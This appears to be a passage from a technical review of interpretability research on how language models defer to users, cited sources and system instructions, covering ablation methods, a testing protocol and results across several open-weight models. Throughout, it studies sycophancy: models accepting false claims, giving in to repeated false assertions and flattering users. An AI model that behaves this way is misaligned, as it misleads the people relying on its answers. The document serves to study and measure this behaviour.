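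Sometimes removing two sets of components does less damage than removing one of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how far ablation reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. Removing the 26 heads known to perform the task reduced it by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the 26 were working, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were missing. The deference example would show the same effect if the rate were above 50 per cent with both components removed. Overlap can't explain such a result, because it could prevent the second removal from adding damage but couldn't make it reverse damage from the first.

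*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small network that classifies sprays of particles. Removing two similar attention heads together had an effect of 0.732, while their separate effects added up to 2.244, and the paper calls the heads strongly redundant. But at least one head must have had an effect of 1.122 or more alone, so removing both did less damage than removing that one. The experimenters removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero. Perhaps zeroing one head created an imbalance that zeroing the other corrected, in which case part of the effect came from the method.

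### Choosing the scale in advance

The two predictions for the example, 30 and 27 per cent, are close enough that the choice of scale hardly matters, but with larger effects it can change the conclusion. Suppose deference is 80 per cent and removing either component alone lowers it to 40. If the components are independent, the predicted deference with both removed is 0 per cent when effects are added in percentage points and 10 per cent when they are added in log-odds. A researcher who observes 10 per cent can therefore report either overlap or independence, depending on the scale. If deference starts at 60 per cent and each removal lowers it to 20, the percentage-point prediction is −20 per cent, which is impossible.

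Log-odds are usually a better choice for a question with two candidate answers. The model's preference depends on the difference between the answers' logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and this difference equals the log-odds. The researcher should calculate the log-odds for each question and then average them. Suppose half the questions start with log-odds of 3 in favour of deferring and half with log-odds of 0, and each removal subtracts 2 from the log-odds of every question. The effects are additive, and the average rate of deference after both removals is 14 per cent. If the researcher instead converted the average rates to log-odds and added the effects, the prediction would be 17 per cent.

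Other scales can mislead more seriously. Jain and colleagues removed pairs of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B while it played a character who agrees out of warmth. They measured the effect as KL divergence, which here reflects how far the next-word probabilities moved from the intact model's. Removing one pair had an effect of 0.032, about 1.74 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Removing another pair had an effect of 0.002, or 0.16 times the sum. Jain and colleagues call the first pair synergistic and the second strongly redundant, describing the heads in the second as backups that can substitute for each other. But removing two backups together should have a larger effect than the sum, as in the 5 per cent case, because when only one is removed, the other compensates for it.

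A simpler explanation for the ratios of 1.74 and 0.16 could be that the heads' effects on the logits add up, without any interaction. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, so the joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects. If they push in opposite directions, the changes nearly cancel and the ratio falls towards zero. Comparing the changes in the logits directly would show whether the effects add up.

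Researchers also need to choose the replacement value in advance. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions among three groups of attention heads in a task where the model chose between the names Bob and Alice. Mean and zero ablation ranked the three pairs of groups in the same order by interaction size, but the gap between the largest and second-largest interactions was 0.750 under one method and 0.413 under the other. Switching methods would have changed the estimated size of the largest interaction, but not which interaction was largest.

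Sampling error is also a problem because the interaction combines four measured rates. With 400 separate questions in each of the four conditions, the interaction in the first example would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 30 per cent from 27. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces this error. Some researchers divide the interaction by the expected joint effect, but *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) warns that this ratio becomes unstable when the expected effect is close to zero. The paper reports one clear interaction, in a medical model where removing attention heads and selected parts of the MLP blocks together had 24 per cent less effect than the sum of their separate effects. It does not interpret the smaller interactions in other models because nobody has replicated them.

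An additive result, even a precise one, can also hide interactions. Deference without both components might be 50 per cent on obscure questions and 10 per cent on familiar ones, with the other three rates the same in both groups. With equal numbers of each, the average would be the 30 per cent that independence predicts, but neither group would fit the prediction. A third component can also hide an interaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing three heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names reduced its preference for the correct one by 0.28, close to the 0.30 predicted from single removals. When the experimenters also removed eight related heads, the joint effect was 1.30, compared with a sum of 0.67.

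### Predicting the effect of larger sets

Two components need only one joint removal, but networks have thousands of parts. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, test additivity across a whole network with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). It gives each component a score and predicts the effect of removing any set from the sum of the scores:

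output after ablation ≈ b + sum of w_i over the components that remain

Here w_i is the score of component i, and b is a constant. To find the scores for one input, the method repeatedly removes a random set of components, records the output each time, and fits the formula by linear regression. Shah and colleagues then removed new random sets and compared the formula's predictions with the actual outputs. They measured the output as the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

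Most of the COAR experiments used image classifiers. One of these, ResNet-50, has 22,720 convolutional filters, which detect small patterns in an image. In tests that removed 5 per cent of the filters at a time, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Scores from removing each filter alone had a correlation of only 0.34, because they measure a filter's effect in an otherwise intact network. COAR instead uses regression to estimate a filter's average effect when other filters are also missing.

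The table gives the rates for the two non-additive outcomes in the deference example, along with the closest fit of an additive formula when all four conditions count equally.

| | Overlap: observed (%) | Overlap: additive fit (%) | Mutual cover: observed (%) | Mutual cover: additive fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| Without A | 50 | 55 | 50 | 44 |
| Without B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 54 |
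| Without both | 50 | 45 | 5 | 11 |

Removing A alone lowers deference by 30 points in both cases, but A's score in the additive formula is 20 points under overlap and 42.5 under mutual cover. Under overlap, the formula underestimates deference in the intact model and in the model missing both components, and overestimates it when only one is missing. Under mutual cover, the errors are reversed. A researcher who sees either pattern can add a term for the pair to the formula and check whether the errors disappear on new ablations.

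For a whole network, the errors are harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for roughly 42 per cent of the variation in a typical case. Some of the rest is estimation error, since Shah and colleagues fitted more than 22,000 scores to 100,000 ablations for each image. Interactions must account for the remainder, because the network gives the same output every time. In a smaller classifier, the correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10 per cent of the filters, 0.70 at 12.5 per cent and 0.68 at 15 per cent. They suggest that a linear formula may not capture the full relationship. Larger ablations may also be less predictable because zeroing more weights pushes activations further from their usual range.

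Accurate predictions overall are weak evidence about whether any particular pair of components interacts. When each ablation removes a random 5 per cent of the components, two given filters are both missing in only about 250 of 100,000 ablations, so they could interact strongly without much effect on the correlation. COAR is therefore more useful for finding candidates than for showing that a user component and a source component are independent.

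Adding a term for every pair is also impractical, since 22,720 filters make about 258 million pairs. Researchers can reduce the number by grouping components. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, separate scores for three groups of heads failed to predict the effect of removing them together, so the experimenters added a term for each pair of groups. This still left a three-way interaction of 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) explains why pairs may not be enough. Three strong pairwise links can come from three unrelated effects or from a single effect that involves all three parts. A researcher with six candidate components for deference could avoid this problem by testing all 64 combinations.

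### A protocol for deference

The following steps would test the claim that deference to users and deference to sources have separate components, which act independently.

1. Measure the two forms separately. For questions that the model gets right when asked plainly, record the log-odds of the wrong answer with no claim, with a user's claim, with a source's claim, and with both.

2. Fit the components on one half of the questions and test them on the other, then exchange the halves. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the experimenters did this with 100 items, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. They also removed a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in one half and 44 in the other but preserved the behaviour, so the control was not simply inactive.

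3. Remove each component alone and measure both forms of deference. If neither removal has a clear effect, a joint removal can't show that the two act independently. *Rule vs.Consequence* reached this point. Steering along its two directions changed the model's moral judgements, but removing them had almost no selective effect, and the paper accordingly makes no claim that they are necessary.

4. Remove both. On prompts where a user and a source both endorse the wrong answer, compare the result with the sum of the single effects in log-odds. On prompts with only a user's claim, removing both components should have the same effect as removing the user component alone, and likewise for sources.

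5. Remove the part that the components share. For two directions u and w of length one, this is the direction of u + w, and it contains (1 + c)/2 of each one's squared length, where c is their cosine. At a cosine of 0.90, that is 95 per cent. Then remove only the direction of u − w, which distinguishes users from sources. If the model relies on that distinction, it should begin to treat them more alike.

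6. Repeat the removals on new prompts without refitting anything. Change the subject of the questions, the wording of the endorsement and its position in the prompt. A component that works only for the phrase "verified source" may represent the phrase.

7. Test unrelated capabilities, including the ability to copy a name or number from the prompt. A component that moves text from the prompt into the answer would look like a deference component if every test involved an answer supplied in the prompt.

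8. Before running the test, write down a result that would refute the claim. For example, the claim could fail if removing the user component lowers deference to sources by more than half as much as deference to users, or if the joint result differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 in log-odds. In the example with a prediction of 27 per cent, the second rule would allow anything from about 19 to 38 per cent. The claim should also fail if removing the shared part eliminates most of both forms while removing the rest has little effect. A confidence interval that includes values on both sides of a limit neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the researcher needs more questions.

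## Removing deference to sources, users and instructions

In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra directly tested whether deference to sources and deference to users have separate components. Following the early steps of the protocol above, they found a direction for each in several open-weight models, removed one direction at a time, and measured how often the model still accepted a wrong answer from a source or a user. They did not remove both directions together, so their results can't show whether the two act independently.

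### Each direction removed under both cues

Every trivia question appeared in two versions that endorsed the same wrong answer. In one, a note above the question attributed the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user followed the question with a claim beginning "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra calculated each direction as a difference in means between the endorsed questions and plain ones. The table shows how the rate of wrong answers changed, in percentage points, when they projected out each direction.

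| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed the answer | Change when a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

As a control, they removed a third direction, which separates the model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. This changed each of the six rates by at most 2.7 points.

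The crossed pattern is clearest in Qwen3.5, where each removal lowered its own form of deference about four times as much as the other. This was hard to see from the model's answers alone, because in a separate test a user's claim increased wrong answers by 85 per cent as much as a source's note did. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model agree with users slightly more often, so the removal did not make it more resistant to every wrong answer.

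The crossing is incomplete in OLMo-3.1. Removing the source direction lowered agreement with users by 37.2 points, at least as much as removing the user direction did, and the two confidence intervals largely overlap. A single mechanism could produce this result if removing the source direction damaged it much more than removing the user direction did.

### Starting rates, floors and layers

Before any removal, both models deferred to sources much more often than to users. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer about 87 per cent of the time when a source endorsed it and 59 per cent when a user did. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 96 and 34 per cent. These starting rates are calculated from the remaining rates and changes that Kumar and Chopra report for each removal. Absolute rates vary between their experiments (Qwen3.5's flip rate in the earlier test was 44.9 per cent), so only comparisons within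 one experiment are safe.

GPT-OSS's rate for users started low, so it had little room to fall. In the behavioural comparison, a user's claim raised its rate of wrong answers by only 20.8 points over the rate with no claim. If the questions here were similar, a fall of 16.1 points is most of what any removal could achieve, and the user direction matters more than it appears to from the table.

There is also a ceiling effect for sources. Removing the user direction reduced GPT-OSS's agreement with sources from 96 to 86 per cent, which divides the odds of a wrong answer by about 3.5. Its agreement with users fell from 34 to 18 per cent, which divides the odds by 2.4. Measured by odds, the removal therefore affected deference to sources more than deference to users, the reverse of the result in percentage points. Odds calculated from average rates are approximate, but this reversal means that,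 in GPT-OSS, whether each removal mainly affects its own cue depends on the scale used.

The crossing does not depend on the scale, because it compares two removals under the same cue. With a source's note, GPT-OSS gave the wrong answer 18 per cent of the time without the source direction and 86 per cent without the user direction. With a user's claim, the order reversed, and the rates were 42 per cent without the source direction and 18 per cent without the user direction.

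For OLMo-3.1, the result depends on the layer. The figures in the table come from layer 22, but Kumar and Chopra also ran the removals at layer 15. There, after they removed the source direction, 23.5 per cent of answers were wrong with a source's note and 55.5 per cent with a user's claim. After they removed the user direction, the rates were 86.0 and 29.0 per cent. Each removal therefore left fewer wrong answers on its own type of prompt than the other removal did. The cosine between the two directions was almost the same at both layers (0.897 and 0.901), so their overlap does not explain the difference between layers. A check on held-out questions gave similar rates at layer 15, but only summary values survive, so nobody can re-examine the individual answers.

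Another control suggests that the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. Kumar and Chopra subtracted the source direction's component along the assistant direction, then ablated what was left. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.005 in both Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, so the subtraction should have turned the source direction by roughly 0.3 degrees. Yet the wrong answers that remained rose from 13.9 to 21.3 per cent in Qwen3.5 and from 23.9 to 36.6 per cent in OLMo-3.1. Such a small rotation should have little effect, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

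Scoring also adds some noise. In a test of the related authority direction, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a tagged answer of 1961. The scoring program counted this as a recovery, although a reader would see the false date first.

### Two models that do not fit

The OLMo-2 result was confounded. At layer 22, removing the source direction lowered agreement with sources by 65.9 points, but removing the assistant direction lowered it by 70.1, even though the two directions are almost at right angles (cosine 0.011). Removing the user direction left agreement with users unchanged. Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their causal claim.

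A later experiment makes the result harder to interpret. It tested three layers of OLMo-2, including layer 22, and for each direction kept the layer that gave the largest reduction. Removing the assistant direction now changed agreement with the same kind of note by only 0.7 points. The rates at layer 16 do cross, but separate runs at that layer gave conflicting results for the assistant direction, and Kumar and Chopra do not treat them as a replication.

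The source and user comparison excludes Gemma-4 because removing its authority direction barely changed its answers. Activity along that direction still rose with the strength of the note's wording, and the model's rate of wrong answers rose too, from about 13 per cent for a hedged note to 67 per cent for a verified source. Gemma-4's deference to sources may depend on several dimensions or several token positions.

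Of the five families, two show a clear crossing, one shows a crossing at one layer but not another, and two provide no usable test.

### How nearly identical directions can have different effects

The source and user directions have a cosine similarity of 0.914 in Qwen3.5, 0.901 in OLMo-3.1 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS, so it is puzzling that removing one spares the behaviour associated with the other. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) notes that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a direction's geometry predicts its effect on behaviour.

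A case with two numbers shows what removal does here. Let the first number record that somebody has endorsed an answer, and let the second record who it was, positive for a source and negative for a user. A source's note adds (1, 0.16) to the activation and a user's claim adds (1, −0.16). The cosine between them is

(1 − 0.0256)/(1 + 0.0256) ≈ 0.95

Projecting the source direction out of the user's contribution gives

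(1, −0.16) − 0.95 × (1, 0.16) ≈ (0.05, −0.31)

Removing the source direction takes out 95 per cent of the shared part of the user's contribution and nearly doubles the part specific to users. It also removes the source's own contribution entirely. Removing the user direction eliminates the user's contribution and leaves 0.05 of the source's contribution in the shared part and 0.31 in the part specific to sources.

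Qwen3.5 still agreed with sources on 76.5 per cent of questions after the user direction was removed, and with users on 42.7 per cent after the source direction was removed. If later layers relied mainly on the part the two directions share, removing either direction would have nearly eliminated both forms of deference. If they rely instead on the part specific to each direction, deference to users could survive the loss of the source direction and even increase, as it did in GPT-OSS.

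The example also suggests that one simple readout is not enough. Suppose the tendency to defer is a weighted sum, a · shared + b · specific. The intact tendencies for sources and users add up to 2a, because the specific parts cancel. After each form loses the other's direction, they add up to only 0.1a, or 5 per cent of the intact total. At GPT-OSS's cosine, only 0.5 per cent would remain. Later layers may read the two endorsements separately. Alternatively, the intact signal may be far stronger than necessary, or the removal may have missed copies of it at other token positions.

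This example ignores any activity that plain questions already have along these directions. If a plain question starts at (5, 0), a source's note takes it to (6, 0.16), and projecting out the source direction leaves about (0.12, −0.78). Removing the source direction would then make every prompt, including a source's note, look like a user's claim, and removing the user direction would make every prompt look like it came from a source. This relabelling alone should therefore raise agreement with users when the user direction is removed, but agreement fell in all three models. Kumar and Chopra could check how much relabelling occurs by reporting the average activity of plain questions along each direction.

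They did not ablate the shared component alone (step 5 of the protocol). In the example, this would mean projecting out (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.16) for the source and (0, −0.16) for the user. Their account of a shared endorsement signal remains an interpretation until someone runs this test.

### Changing who made the claim

Kumar and Chopra did manipulate the specific part by itself, in an experiment they call attribution patching. They averaged activations over all the tokens of the endorsement, and calculated how far a source's note (s) and a user's claim (u) each moved the average from plain prompts. They then took the difference and removed whatever lay along the shared part:

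m = (s + u)/2

d = (s − u) minus its projection onto m

In the two-number example, m is (1, 0) and d is (0, 0.32), so adding or subtracting a multiple of d changes only the second number, which records who spoke.

The patching test also corrects two flaws in the removal test. First, the removal test put the source's note before the question and the user's claim after it, and position alone affects deference. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of a prompt to the end increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Second, the user in the removal test was only "pretty sure", while the source stated the answer flatly. In the main version of the patching test, the prompt identifies the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quotes the same sentence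 in both cases.

The table gives results for 512 new questions, in percentage points. A model counts as deferring if it assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the correct one.

| Model | Extra deference to sources before patching | Source's note patched towards user | User's claim patched towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
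| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The patch removed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap between sources and users. It also worked at the four neighbouring layers, with two other wordings, and whether the endorsement came before the question or after the options. In Qwen3.5, stronger patches had steadily larger effects, and patches on random or shuffled groups of tokens changed the rate by at most 0.51 points.

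With a more direct wording, the gaps were 34.8, 86.5 and 58.8 points. In all three models, the gap in the table is 57.8 per cent of the corresponding figure. Such close agreement is unusual for networks from three different developers, so an independent replication is desirable.

The patch is good evidence that these models represent who made a claim and use that information to choose an answer. It is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms for deferring to sources and users, because a single mechanism that discounts users' claims would respond to the patch in the same way.

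### Other formats and longer conversations

Removing the source direction also reduces wrong answers when the endorsement does not look like the notes used to find that direction. Kumar and Chopra put the source's claim in a system message, and separately in a block formatted as a retrieved document. In the four families other than Gemma-4, removing the source direction lowered the rate of wrong answers by 20.3 to 26.0 points with the system message and by 22.5 to 31.2 points with the retrieved document. Removing the user direction lowered it by 3.6 to 5.4 points across both formats. These figures come from the most favourable layer for each removal, but they are evidence against the idea that the source direction represents only the format of the note.

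Evidence for a shared component comes from conversations in which a user keeps asserting something false. Kumar and Chopra used 100 five-round dialogues from SYCON, a benchmark for this behaviour. They added the authority direction, which they had found using only sources, whenever the model was about to reply. Among dialogues in which the model had at first rejected the false premise, the share in which it later gave in rose from 39 to 91 per cent in GPT-OSS and from 45 to 63 per cent in Qwen3.5. A second language model judging the same replies also found large increases in both, but the smaller increases in the OLMo models and Gemma-4 almost disappeared.

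The size of these effects is uncertain because they come from the strongest setting in a sweep. With a weaker setting at the same layer of GPT-OSS, the share of dialogues in which the model gave in fell from 38.8 to 24.5 per cent. The strongest setting also damaged some of the text. In one published dialogue, GPT-OSS stopped correcting the user and then began repeating itself, and the judge scored every round as accepting the premise. Some of the rise to 91 per cent may therefore be due to damaged text.

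A vector built from examples of sycophancy transferred poorly in the other direction. Steering against it in three models lowered agreement with wrong sources by 3.3 to 17.0 points and agreement with wrong users by at most 2.8 points, which left most of both problems in place.

### Authority without an average direction

Another experiment seems to contradict the idea of a general direction for authority. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three smaller models multiple-choice medical questions with a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." When the hint was wrong, accuracy fell to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had little effect.

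For each question where the physician's hint had flipped the model's answer, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the activation without the hint from the activation with it, then added the difference to the activation for the question without the hint. This reproduced 63 to 82 per cent of the flips. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced no more than 7 per cent, about the same as a random vector. They conclude that the signal is entangled with the content of each question and is not a general instruction to trust more.

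The design favours this result because the experiment used activations from the last token of the prompt, at a late layer where the hinted letter overtakes the correct one. A difference measured there will largely encode the particular letter the model is about to give, such as B. Adding that difference to the same question would naturally produce B, while averaging over questions with different letters would cancel most of it. Kumar and Chopra generally found their directions at the endorsement itself, and often in earlier layers. Both results could be correct if a general endorsement signal appears first and later layers turn it into support for a specific answer.

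The user's claimed expertise in Kumar and Chopra's prompts may matter less than it seems. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and did not represent that expertise internally. First-person statements such as "I believe" produced more agreement than statements about what other people believe. If this holds for the newer models, the user direction represents a user's assertion rather than an expert's.

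### System instructions against users

Developers usually want a model to rank instructions by where they come from, an arrangement called the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as

system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool output

where ≻ means "takes priority over".

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared this hierarchy with social authority inside Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained two incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write at most four. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In the rest, both appeared in the user's message, attributed to a chief executive and an intern, to *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of people.

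Zeng trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The probe directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another but had cosines near zero with the direction for system–user conflicts. This suggests that the model represents obeying the system differently from yielding to social authority. However, the social and system–user conflicts also differed in layout and outcome (the model usually followed the social authority but rarely the system), and probes can pick up such differences.

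Zeng then tried to make the model obey the system by adding a vector that pointed from system–user conflicts towards conflicts between a majority and a minority. Zeng tested this by asking for the capital of China, with one party requesting fewer than five words and the other more than thirty. Replies became shorter whichever party had requested the short answer. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, but a vector that only shortens replies would produce the same result.

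In a larger study from August 2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program could check, and tested eight models on them. The share of conflicts in which the model followed the system instruction ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. They also put both instructions in the user's message to see whether the system channel itself made a difference. Using the system channel increased compliance by 0.45 in Gemma-4-31B but reduced it by 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B.

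A probe predicted which side Llama-3.1-8B would take with 97 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording reached 80 per cent, so the activations added 17 points. Three standard methods of finding the direction separated the outcomes with 81 to 97 per cent accuracy, but the average cosines between their directions were only 0.02 to 0.30. This weakens any inference from low cosines between probes, including Zeng's, although Zeng used one method throughout.

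Balp-Straffon and colleagues next steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. Steering with the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised compliance with the system from 0.132 to 0.530, not counting replies that had broken down. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance was 0.395 with the average and 0.11 to 0.26 with the separate directions. The direction that best separated the outcomes in these conflicts gave a compliance of only 0.156.

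These results are mixed on whether obedience to the system is a single disposition. The average worked, which suggests that the four conflicts have something in common. But two of the eight combinations of conflict and role showed no response, and in two other models, probes trained on one category of instruction predicted the outcome in other categories little better than chance.

Both studies of instructions used steering without removing a component, so they can't show that any direction is necessary for following system instructions. They also don't show whether obedience and belief share components. Kumar and Chopra's test with a system message doesn't show this either, because the message stated a supposed fact and gave no order. GPT-OSS-20B appears in both their study and the benchmark of 41 conflicts, so a researcher could remove the model's source direction and check whether it still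 follows system instructions as often.

### A single control for context against memory

The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from a study that did not distinguish between speakers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to use the statement or to ignore it. The correct answer was England in the first case and France in the second. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this task and looked for where the model represents which answer to give.

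Copying attention outputs from one kind of prompt to the other showed that layers 12 to 16 control whether the model answers from the statement in the prompt or from its own knowledge. Minder and colleagues trained a single direction at layer 16 so that swapping the activation's value along it would swap the answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set that value by hand, to 6 for the statement in the prompt and −6 for the model's own knowledge. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer under both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent with the written instructions.

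The same direction worked in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without this fine-tuning. It produced both answers correctly 73 per cent of the time, much more often than written instructions did. It also worked in the base model when the prompt contained ten worked examples, but failed completely without them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. They argue that this control is a fundamental part of how language models choose between context and memory, since fine-tuning did not create it in the unmodified models.

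This result supports the view that deference to claims is ordinary updating on information in the prompt. A user's claim and a cited source are both context, so one control might govern deference to both. But the experimenters never varied who made the statement, and they derived the direction from explicit instructions to use or ignore the statement. They also trained the direction to change the answer as much as possible, which can exaggerate its importance. They list instruction-following among the behaviours still to test.

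A single control is compatible with Kumar and Chopra's crossing if sources and users affect it through separate components. This loosely fits the order of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where the control is at layer 16 and Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's wrong answer overtakes the correct one from layer 17. A direct test would be to set the control to −6 on prompts in which a user or a source endorses a wrong answer. If agreement fell equally for both, the two forms of deference would depend on a common final step, even if their earlier components were separate.

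### Deference to developers

There is much less evidence about deference to the company that trained the model. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which Zeng cites, gives developer messages priority over user messages, but "developer" there means the business that builds a product on the model, which this report calls the deployer. The studies of system instructions therefore concern deference to deployers.

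An experimenter can write a prompt that names the company that trained the model and states its policy, then remove the name and see whether the model complies less. This would measure the response to an attributed instruction, much like the tests with sources. But the company influences the model mainly through training, which leaves no passage in the prompt to delete and no matched prompt without it. To separate the effect of the name from that of the policy, a researcher could attribute the same instruction to the company, to a deployer and to nobody, and then remove the source direction in each case. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so they don't show whether deference to developers is a separate component or part of another.

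## Forms of agreement and forms of refusal: one mechanism or several

The experiments on sources, users and system instructions varied who the model defers to. Other researchers keep that party the same, nearly always the user, and vary what the model does, such as agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, paying a compliment or abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Most of them conclude that sycophancy has several mechanisms. Researchers who applied similar methods to refusal, another product of post-training, found directions that look different but have almost the same effect when added.

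### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues define agreement by comparing the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*:

sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

Praise means exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is right. The model counts as knowing an answer only if it gives the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one and produces it in at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies.

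The questions cover arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For each one, Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote replies that agreed or disagreed with the user, with and without praise. They ran the models on these finished replies, read the residual stream at the last token and calculated a difference in means for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

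In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, where genuine and sycophantic agreement overlap, a classifier could not tell the two apart. It recognised all but 42 of 20,000 disagreeing replies, but it labelled 5,072 of 10,000 genuine agreements as sycophantic, no better than guessing. Using late layers, it identified 94 per cent of the genuine agreements and 93 per cent of the sycophantic ones.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, in the targeted behaviour and in whichever of the other two changed more.

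| Model | Direction | Change in target behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
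| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering always changed the target behaviour much more than the others. But in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the praise direction changed one form of agreement by 7.9 points, slightly more than the sycophantic direction changed its own target (7.1 points). The praise direction had a much stronger effect overall in that model, so its side effects may only reflect the strength of the intervention.

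### Would a single tendency to agree pass the test?

The main questions could show little of any side effect on agreement because, after filtering, the unsteered models already accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If a model had one general tendency to agree, strengthening it would make the model accept more false claims but hardly any more true ones, and weakening it would make the model reject more true claims but hardly any more false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement, so their interventions would have looked selective even if a single tendency produced both.

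Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, largely avoids this problem. In one example, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its replies and with true claims in 6.2 per cent, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation to 45.3 per cent and barely changed agreement with true claims, which fell to 6.0 per cent. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1 per cent and agreement with misinformation only to 50.7 per cent. This is evidence against a single tendency behind both kinds of agreement, although the effects are small given that the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

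The results from SYCON, the benchmark of repeated false assertions, are mixed. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one.

Even if the TruthfulQA result holds up, it does not follow that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms. A sycophantic agreement is a false statement, and a genuine one is true. Researchers have found that language models represent truth along linear directions, and Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted eight of their nine datasets from a study that did so. Suppose the activation at the end of a reply contains a if the reply agrees with the user and t if it is true, with a and t at right angles. If the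 four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the differences in means are

sycophantic direction ∝ a − t

genuine direction ∝ a + t

and the cosine between them is

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 7 per cent as long as a, and 0.07 when t is 93 per cent as long. A single agreement signal combined with a truth signal that grows stronger in the middle layers would therefore produce the observed cosines.

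The same two signals would make steering selective. Adding a − t pushes the model to agree and to say something false. When the user's claim is false, both pushes make the model more likely to accept it. When the claim is true, the two pushes oppose each other and roughly cancel. Steering would therefore increase sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement about the same, even though the model has only one mechanism for agreeing.

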